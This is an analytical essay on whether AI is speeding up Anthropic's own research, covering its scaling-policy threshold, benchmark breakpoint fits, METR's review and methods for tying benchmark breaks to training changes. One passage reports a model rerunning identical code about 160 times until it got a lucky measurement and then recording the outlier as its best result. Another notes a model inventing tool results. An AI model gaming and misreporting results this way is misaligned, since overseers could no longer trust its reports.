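Anthropic has a practical reason to ask whether AI-assisted research is speeding up its progress, because its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress roughly doubles, partly because of AI. To apply the threshold, the company has to judge from a short benchmark history how much progress has accelerated and why. In April 2026 Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed it to human researchers. In November it determined that it had met the threshold.

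### A threshold that depends on pace and cause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. One of those risks is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the threshold in version 3.1 of the policy, which applied in April 2026. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by automating research enough to dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic did not want to count acceleration from other sources, such as hiring more people or buying more computing power, which would also trigger a threshold based on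 the overall pace alone.

Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the current policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's test. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating that research caused the increase, rather than computing power or other inputs.

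The two versions can give different results. Suppose progress runs at 2.2 times the old pace and AI accounts for half of the increase. AI alone has then raised the pace by 60%, which falls short of the doubling in version 3.1. But the overall pace has more than doubled and AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase, so this case could pass the newer test as Cotra describes it. The newer test also counts expected progress, so Anthropic can cross the threshold before any break appears in its scores.

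Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If progress has not sped up, AI has probably not accelerated it. This reasoning needs a series long enough to reveal a change, and it fails if something else slowed progress at the same time. For example, a company running out of easy improvements might keep its old pace only because AI made up the difference.

### The AECI and its three breakpoints

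The AECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale using the same method as the ECI. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with ECI scores.

Anthropic based the trend on its own models, each at its best-scoring setting, and dropped any that did not set a new record. This left only a few points, but Anthropic argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out.

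It then fitted two lines and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It put the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the break date, and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

Fixing the breakpoints avoids the bias of picking the best of many dates, but all three come just before a model that Anthropic already knew to be unusually strong. The late segments are also extremely short. With the last breakpoint, the later line is fitted to only two points, the breakpoint model and Mythos Preview, so it passes through both exactly. A minimum segment length of three points would rule out that breakpoint.

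Two invented histories show what can be learned from the range of ratios. Both start at 100, rise by two points per release up to release 7 and reach 124 at release 10. In the first, the two-point pace continues through release 9, and the last model rises by eight points. In the second, the pace doubles to four points per release after release 7. Each fitted line includes the breakpoint model.

| | Scores at releases 7 to 10 | Ratio, break at 7 | Break at 8 | Break at 9 |
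|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outstanding model | 112, 114, 116, 124 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Lasting speed-up after release 7 | 112, 116, 120, 124 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's range closely resembles the first row. If progress had sped up steadily over the three preceding models, the choice of breakpoint should have made little difference. The wide range suggests that most of the bend came from Mythos Preview itself. One model is not enough to tell whether the change will last, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know.

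### How Anthropic checked the bend

Anthropic refitted the index after dropping families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the slope ratio was relatively stable. It also concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both findings can be true if every version bent upwards but by different amounts. However, the size of the bend determines whether the ratio reaches a threshold of 2.

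As a second check, Anthropic refitted the whole index at each earlier release date, using only the scores available then. This tested whether every new model looks like a break from the trend at release and returns to it as more results arrive, in which case Mythos Preview's departure would not be unusual. Anthropic published no figures from this check.

The error bars on the scores are probably too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. If a model's score behaves like an average over benchmarks, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks moves the score only about half as much as drawing a new set would. The bars would then need to be about twice as wide to cover the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic considers the greatest source of uncertainty.

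Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, and few were close to its level. This made its score one of the least certain in the series, and the bend depends on that score.

### Four reasons for not crediting AI

The slope ratio was at or near the relevant threshold, so Anthropic's conclusion depended on how it explained the cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

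Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the advances are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

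The second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave the people who built it, while Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show only in later models. A trend in released models is therefore weak evidence about whether the newest one has crossed the threshold, and if the feedback loop had begun, the trend would show it late.

Anthropic also argued that making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same factor. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold uplift would increase it by only about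 30%.

Finally, when Anthropic followed up early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed at first.

Anthropic based the decision less on these than on its daily experience that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model ran about 160 further experiments at the end of an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three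 months' work on the software around it.

Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR agreed that the risk from that model was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

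Anthropic was less confident in its April conclusion than in its conclusion about any earlier model, and outside testing gave some grounds for the lower confidence. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, although the problem had unusually clear and quick feedback.

### From April to August

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after publishing the card. The model was much weaker than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and could not lower the frontier trend. The bend would still depend on a single point until a model stronger than Mythos Preview extended the series.

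Later estimates were lower than the top of the April range. Mowshowitz reports a ratio of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model, and a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's estimate came close to the threshold in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

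The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "roughly two" would have described it better than "not yet two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### METR's investigation

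Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic offered one team member a job during the process. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

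METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is again the AECI. Its scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range, so reporting only the interval would leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

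One of those choices was whether to include other companies' models, and including them lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's apparent acceleration would come partly from an error in the baseline.

Epoch AI's public index also shows a smaller change for the industry as a whole. Its frontier rose by about 19 points a year between August 2025 and November 2026, about 1.2 times the pace Epoch AI found after April 2024.

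METR also says an unusually slow historical rate could lead to overestimating the acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so an average over a slow period would set it too low. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which adds to the uncertainty.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

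METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level by itself. At that share, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to double it. METR's central figures therefore fall short of the AI-caused doubling in version 3.1 of the policy, but they come close to meeting the newer test, which is based on the overall pace.

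The 80% refers to the acceleration at the time of the report, not to the start of the acceleration. METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads the report as giving those factors a larger role in that period. This fits Anthropic's claim that human advances explained Mythos Preview. One cause may have started the faster trend while another kept it going. If so, even a perfectly dated break would identify only the cause that started it.

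Training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation, since laboratories have been spending more on it every year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Other inputs are harder to exclude. Shifting computing power towards capabilities research, for example, could speed up progress without any help from AI. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

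The evidence for the 80% included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model, and most of it is not public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

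Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, calculates the size of the effect on researchers that the estimate requires. If a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

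Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as progress continues, so Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

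Anthropic's calculation in April implied that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift. Under that relationship, a twelvefold uplift raises the pace by only about 60%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strongly progress depends on researchers' labour rather than on experiments. The reported uplift is also uncertain, and METR's own criticism of such surveys applies to it.

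The researchers interviewed also gave different explanations. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the description "non-AI factor". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

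### A larger model or a faster climb

Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than the earlier Opus models. A company that starts training larger models may get a one-off improvement and then continue at its old pace. This would be a level shift, but fitting two lines that are required to meet would make it look like a steeper slope.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone allow this reading, in which there is a single step at Mythos and no other change in the rate. METR based its answer on unreleased models, which kept improving after Mythos Preview at more than the old rate. Including the recent unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

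A rough calculation shows how later models could distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the AECI was rising by 29 points a year on the new trend. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If Mythos had brought only a jump, the frontier should have gained about 10 more points over the next eight months, whereas METR's trend implies about 19. That nine-point difference should be visible even in noisy scores.

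But a jump and a change of slope could have happened together. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. At 1.63 times the old pace, the frontier would gain about 17 points in eight months. That is less than three points below METR's trend, a difference too small to establish with so few uncertain scores. METR's evidence against a jump alone is therefore much stronger than its evidence for a ratio near 2.

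The internal models may also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of theirs, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the errors within each pair are probably related.

METR's finding that growth in training compute did not accelerate does not fully exclude a jump. As dprkay points out, the finding could rule out only a steeper slope, leaving open a change in level from one unusually large training run. It is also possible that Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it, which would make Mythos look like a larger step than it was.

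Without the Mythos models, the line through the Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line, so the two would soon cross. dprkay suggests that Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos's output. If so, an analyst who took the Opus slope as Anthropic's underlying pace would mistake a temporary catch-up for a lasting acceleration.

The date of the jump also matters for identifying its cause. A model can affect its successors only after a delay, because researchers must learn to use it and training takes months. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in scores than improvements to later training. If AI help caused a change of slope that began with Mythos Preview, that help probably came from an earlier model such as Opus 4.5 rather than Mythos itself.

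### Reasoning models arriving late

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts the change of slope but gives it an older cause. When nostalgebraist separates the ECI frontier by company, the 2024 speed-up appears at OpenAI, whose models took over the frontier, and not at Anthropic. The pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, and that change is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

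If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should now move four times as fast as before 2024, but it does not. Each company seems to have had one doubling, at different times. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could then have caused Anthropic's doubling, with the effect appearing more than a year later than at OpenAI.

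This account also explains why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers. OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the industry's trend between March 2024 and October 2025, so the baseline was higher and the later increase smaller. A change in the mix of companies can also make a total grow faster when no company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the combined total moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rose.

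Anthropic's new pace has lasted, but this does not favour either explanation, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted. OpenAI's pace in 2026 is more informative. If AI-assisted research speeds up progress in general, OpenAI, which had already adopted reasoning models, should have sped up a second time that year.

There is some evidence that pretraining progress sped up. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two line segments to these values and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

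OpenAI took these measurements on base models, which have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so a late change in reasoning training cannot directly explain the break. Larger pretraining runs could also have caused the break. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the result may not extend to other subjects, and the new trend covers less than a year. A sevenfold change in the slope of log-perplexity also doesn't amount to a sevenfold change in the pace of capability gains, because there is no fixed conversion between log-perplexity and ECI points.

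The OpenAI data therefore weaken the claim that each company sped up only once, but they do not show that AI caused the second speed-up. They also do not rule out reasoning training as the cause of Anthropic's bend in late 2025, which would be consistent with METR's view that other factors played a part at that time.

### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

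Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go.

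The AECI could not have settled the matter. A ratio of 2 is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the models Anthropic based its expectation on have no scores yet.

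## What it takes to link a break to a training change

Anthropic could ask its own researchers where the gains in Claude Mythos Preview came from. Outside analysts usually have only scores, release dates and what laboratories publish about their training. To credit a break to a training change, they have to show that the change came early enough to affect the models after the break, that those models would have improved less without it, and that its effect was large enough to produce the break.

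### Where the inference from date to cause fails

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI break is 17 months long. If laboratories adopt an important new practice every three months on average, the interval contains five or six of them, and the date is no reason to favor any one of them as the cause.

A benchmark history dates each model by its release, but the training happened earlier. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before it published the system card. Laboratories rarely publish such dates, so nobody knows the typical lag. If it ranges from six weeks to seven months, a break between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024 could come from a training change made any time from mid-August 2022 to early July 2024. This widens the range of possible dates from 17 months to almost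 23.

Because of the lag, an analyst also has to say whether the proposed cause is a product's release or the training method behind it. The release of o1-preview came too late to explain a break in spring 2024, but OpenAI was developing the method before the release and could have used parts of it in earlier models.

A break is harder to link to one change when several arrive together. Laboratories increased reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and computing power per answer within a few months of one another. If every model after some date had all three and no earlier model had any, every way of dividing the credit among them would fit the scores equally well. More data of the same kind would not help, because the analyst needs models that have one of the three without the others.

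New methods also spread gradually. Suppose a method doubles the pace of progress from 8 to 16 points a year, but laboratories phase it in steadily over twelve months. Scores follow one straight line before that year, a steeper one after it, and a curve in between. If extended, the two lines meet six months after the method was first used, so a search that fits joined lines would date the break to around then, even though nothing in particular happened at that time. The curve is never more than one point above the two lines. The typical error in a recent ECI score is nearly twice that, so it would probably be impossible to tell from the data that the change was gradual.

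Because of this uncertainty, an analyst who looks for a cause only after seeing the break date can make many different methods fit it. A method that seems too early may have spread slowly or taken a long time to affect scores, and one that seems too late may have been used privately before it was published.

### Two precedents from policy evaluation

Economists face the same difficulties when they evaluate public policies. In the mid-1990s Boston started a programme to reduce homicides among young people. It had no control group and no exact start date, so a simple before-and-after comparison was impossible. In *Testing for Structural Breaks in the Evaluation of Programs*, Piehl, Cooper and colleagues (2003) treated the date of the break as unknown and tested each month as a candidate, allowing for trend and season. They then judged the largest break against thresholds that account for testing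 many months.

The largest break fell in the summer of 1996, soon after the programme began. Since the search did not use the programme's timing, this agreement is evidence in the programme's favour. A break at a random date in a six-year monthly series would have about a 4% chance of falling in any particular three-month season. But the test could not distinguish the programme from anything else that changed in Boston that summer. Youth homicide was also falling in many other American cities in those years, and one city's history is not enough to tell how much of the fall would have happened without the programme.

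Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) used comparison groups in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*. They searched for lasting drops in carbon dioxide emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, without giving the program the dates of any policies. Their model compared each country with others at a similar stage of development, and allowed for economic output, population, weather and each country's own trend. If a country's industrial emissions fell by 15% while those of comparable countries fell by 10%, only the difference of 5 percentage points would point to something specific to that country. The effects of a worldwide recession or a fall in the price of solar panels would mostly cancel out.

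The search found 69 breaks, with an average reduction of 19.4%. Stechemesser and colleagues looked for causes only after this search, using a database of about 1,500 policies that governments had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They applied the same rule to every break, accepting any policy in the same country and sector within a two-year interval around the break date. Of the 69 breaks, 63 had at least one matching policy.

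The fixed rule kept them from stretching the interval to include a favoured policy that fell just outside it. But chance alone might produce a match rate close to the reported 91%. The 1,500 policies average about nine per country and sector over 25 years. If they had come at random times, and the interval extends two years either side of the break, a randomly chosen date would have a matching policy about 84% of the time. That figure would be lower if the policies came in clusters. The comparison with other countries is therefore much stronger evidence that something happened in a country than the policy match is of what happened.

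About 70% of the matched breaks were matched to two or more policies. British emissions from electricity broke downwards in 2015 and 2016, which earlier research had attributed mostly to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013. According to the database, Britain had also tightened air pollution standards, announced the end of coal power and supported renewable energy in several ways. In China, industrial emissions broke in 2016, three years after the first of seven pilot carbon markets opened. By then China had also expanded finance for energy efficiency and cut fossil fuel subsidies. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that one policy may account for most of a combined effect. In slides on the study, co-author Schwarz calls it "challenging" to identify the policies within the uncertainty around a break.

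A search for breaks also misses slow improvements. The search by Stechemesser and colleagues could detect only emission reductions of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the sector and group of countries. Michael Grubb of University College London objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, that this leaves out the cumulative effect of thousands of smaller measures. Stechemesser and colleagues put the total reduction from their breaks at 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without any climate policy, and attributed a reduction of 27.5 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2022 to all policies together. The two studies differ in method and scope, so gradual effects may not explain the whole gap. In AI, steady improvements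 in training data or algorithms could likewise account for much of the progress without producing a break.

For AI, the closest thing to a control group is a company or a type of task that the training change did not affect. The tasks in WeirdML, a benchmark where progress did not speed up, may be an example. Companies make poor controls because they copy one another's methods and can train on one another's output. If a rival gains half as much from a new method as the company that introduced it, comparing the two shows only half of the effect.

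### Giving old and new models the same training

Researchers can sometimes apply a suspected cause to existing AI models themselves, which they can't do with countries. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this for 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The suspected cause was training on the kind of task that a benchmark sets, such as answering multiple-choice questions. A model can be trained this way without seeing the benchmark's own questions, so it differs from cheating.

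One study divided language models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around that time, laboratories' technical reports began describing practices such as adding worked instructions to the pretraining text, so there was a reason to choose the date apart from the scores. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

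Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to about zero on both benchmarks. But the remaining lead on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the result is still compatible with a true lead of up to about six points, a third of the original. On MMLU the limit is about 1.4 points.

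The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. When they gave only some of the older models the extra practice, those models gained an advantage over the rest similar to that of the real newer models. Training both groups further on the same tasks removed this advantage. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a matching date, because they both created and removed the difference.

Changing the question format helped to show that the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally taken to be the option whose text it gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised questions would not explain this, because the questions were the same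 in both formats.

When the same models are divided by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese text lead those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. That lead also disappeared after equal training. Without the experiment, an analyst might have concluded that Chinese text makes models better at mathematics.

The same extra training explained only part of the newer models' lead on harder benchmarks. It reduced the lead by 19% on MMLU Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, and both remaining leads were statistically significant. The newer models may have been better in other ways, or the training material may not have resembled these tests closely enough. A further test on MMLU Pro, which offers ten options per question, gives some support to the second possibility. When the researchers cut the options to four, the remaining lead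 was no longer significant.

A history of these models' MMLU scores could therefore contain a real level shift caused by training and still be misleading about how much the models knew. The experiment covers models with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that their developers had made available for further training. Outsiders cannot retrain most of the models that set records on the ECI.

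### Two models built on one base

The Chinese company DeepSeek built an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on the same pretrained base. Differences between the two therefore cannot come from pretraining data, model size or pretraining compute.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put V3's time horizon at 30 minutes, and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1's at 35. In a later evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR put V3 at 18.5 minutes and R1 at 26.9, with overlapping confidence intervals. The later figures make R1's time horizon 45% longer than V3's, which is just over half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the pace METR measured on its original tasks for models since 2024. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon more than four times as long as GPT-4o's. The training that turned the V3 base into R1 gave a much smaller gain than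 the gain from GPT-4o to o1, and those two OpenAI models may have differed in many other ways.

The overlap does not mean that R1 and V3 are equally capable. If they attempt the same tasks, their time horizons share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when we compare them. The right check is to redraw the tasks many times, recalculate both time horizons on each draw and count how often R1's is longer.

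The testing set-up also adds doubt. V3's estimated time horizon fell by 11.5 minutes between the two evaluations, more than the 8.4-minute gap between the models in the second. METR had found V3 very sensitive to the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act on a computer. R1 sometimes called tools incorrectly or invented their results, so it may reason better than its time horizon suggests. Better tool use could therefore lengthen a later model's time horizon even if its reasoning had not improved.

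The ECI comparison is similarly uncertain. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, R1 scores 139.3 and V3 scores 136.5, a gap of 2.8 points. That is about half of the 5.7 points or so that the faster pace since April 2024 had added to the frontier by the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 7.6 points, so reasoning training could account for none of the acceleration or all of it. The V3 in this comparison is also an updated version from March 2025, two months after R1, and DeepSeek could have applied what it had learned from R1.

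DeepSeek trained even the original V3 partly on the output of an early R1 model, so comparing it with R1 probably understates what reasoning training added. But the comparison may also overstate the effect of the training itself, because R1 writes much more before answering and so uses more computing power per question. Limiting both models to the same amount of text would help separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computing power.

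A single pair also shows only a difference in level at one time. To find out whether reinforcement learning made progress faster, we would need similar pairs from successive generations. If this training added half a doubling to one base model's time horizon and one and a half doublings to another's a year later, its growing contribution would have added one doubling a year to the pace. If it added half a doubling every time, the gain would be one-off, and something else would have to explain a lasting speed-up.

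### Separating method, data and computing power

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues held pretraining compute constant and changed the training data. The two DeepSeek models share a base model and differ in their later training. Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 kept the same model and changed only how much it reasoned, which more than doubled its compute multiplier. None of these comparisons shows how much of a single gain came from method, data or computing power, because that requires changing them separately and in combination.

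The invented scores below show why the combinations matter. A laboratory trains four models with the same computing power, one for each combination of old or new data with an old or new training method.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 56 |
| New data | 54 | 68 |

The new method raises the score by 6 points with the old data and by 14 with the new data. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one overstates or understates the method's share. Of the total gain of 18 points, the new data alone brings 4, the new method alone brings 6, and the other 8 appear only when the laboratory uses both. Arithmetic cannot determine which of the two should get the credit for those 8 points.

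Adding computing power as a third factor doubles the number of models to eight. Laboratories can afford to train that many only if the models are small, and the result may not hold for large ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the effect of practice depends on scale. Without extra practice, the older models began to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A model between those two levels beats random guessing only if it has had the practice. A much larger model would do so anyway, so the practice would explain less of its score.

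### An order of work

An analyst who wants to attribute a break to a training change could run the following checks. The quickest come first because if one fails, the later ones are unnecessary.

1. Check the measurements. Confirm the release dates, use one test procedure throughout, and repeat the search on a scale that allows for floors and ceilings. This excludes breaks that come from saturation or from a change in testing.

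2. Test whether there is a break. Run the search on simulated series with no change of pace, and compare the broken line with a smoothly accelerating curve. The simulations exclude breaks that chance would often produce, and the comparison guards against dating a gradual change.

3. Find all the plausible dates, using both separate and joined lines. Then subtract the shortest and longest plausible lags between training and release. A training change outside the resulting range is an unlikely cause, although one that spread slowly could still have contributed.

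4. Write down the candidates before looking at any further scores. For each, record when laboratories adopted it, which companies and tasks it should have affected, and whether it should have produced a jump or a steeper slope. Include duller candidates, such as larger training runs or a change in which company leads. An analyst who has done this cannot adjust the explanation to fit the next result.

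5. Look at models and tasks that the change should not have affected. If they sped up at the same time and by the same amount, a cause common to all of them, such as faster growth in computing power, is more likely. If only the expected group sped up, common causes become less likely, but anything else specific to that group remains possible.

6. Compare models that differ in as little as possible. Two models with the same base exclude differences in pretraining. Equal limits on how much they write also exclude a difference in computing power per answer. Where researchers can retrain the models, they should add the suspected cause to an old model and see whether it reproduces the gain.

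7. Compare the size of the effect with the size of the break. If a method adds three points and the break has added eleven, the method is at most part of the explanation. For a change of slope, repeat the comparison across several generations of models. This step guards against giving a real but minor cause credit for the whole break.

8. Predict the next results. If a training method caused the break, a company that adopts it late should speed up late, and the gain should be largest on the tasks that the method trains. Coincidences around the original date cannot produce this pattern, although a second change that spreads along with the method still could.

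Outsiders can do the first five steps with public data, and the last one if companies disclose when they adopt a method. The two model comparisons require open models or a laboratory's cooperation. A laboratory could make these comparisons much easier by publishing scores for the same base model before and after each stage of training, with the dates and the computing power used.
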